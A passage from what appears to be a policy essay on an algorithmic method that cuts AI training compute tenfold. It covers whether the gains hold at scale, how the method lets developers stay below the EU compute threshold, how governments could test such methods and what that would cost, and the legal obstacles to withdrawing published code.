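In the first week, nobody could be sure that the method mattered. Muon's advantage shrank at larger scale until Moonshot modified the optimizer, and many other promising results from small models probably don't hold up at larger scale either. A run of 10²² FLOP would take the university seven and a half months and a company with 1,000 H100s about seven hours. Large companies would therefore be the first to learn whether the method works at scale, and they would have good commercial reasons not to disclose it.

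With the method, a small group could use 10²² FLOP to train a model that used to take 10²³. But V4-Pro, which is free, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so criminals would do better to wait for a company to use the method and release the weights than to train their own model.

A mid-sized developer would gain more. It could stay below the EU's threshold by spending 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and still train a model that would previously have taken 9 × 10²⁵. To cover the same capabilities as before, the EU would have to lower its threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP. Stanford's Marin run, which used 2.7 × 10²⁴, would then be above it.

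A government could test the method without waiting for a rival's model by training one model the ordinary way with 10²³ FLOP and another the new way with 10²² FLOP, then comparing them. Together the runs need about 76,000 H100-hours, which is three days on 1,000 chips and costs around $200,000 at the rental prices given earlier. Twenty such tests a year would cost about $4 million. Choosing twenty methods from thousands of papers would be harder, and the people best able to choose mostly work for universities or for companies with a stake in the results.

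If the test succeeded within two months, officials would have perhaps four more months before the first open model arrived. They could warn software companies, push for faster patching and reconsider how much their chip controls still achieve. They could hardly withdraw the method, because others would have copied the code within hours. An order to take it down would also face a serious legal challenge, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.
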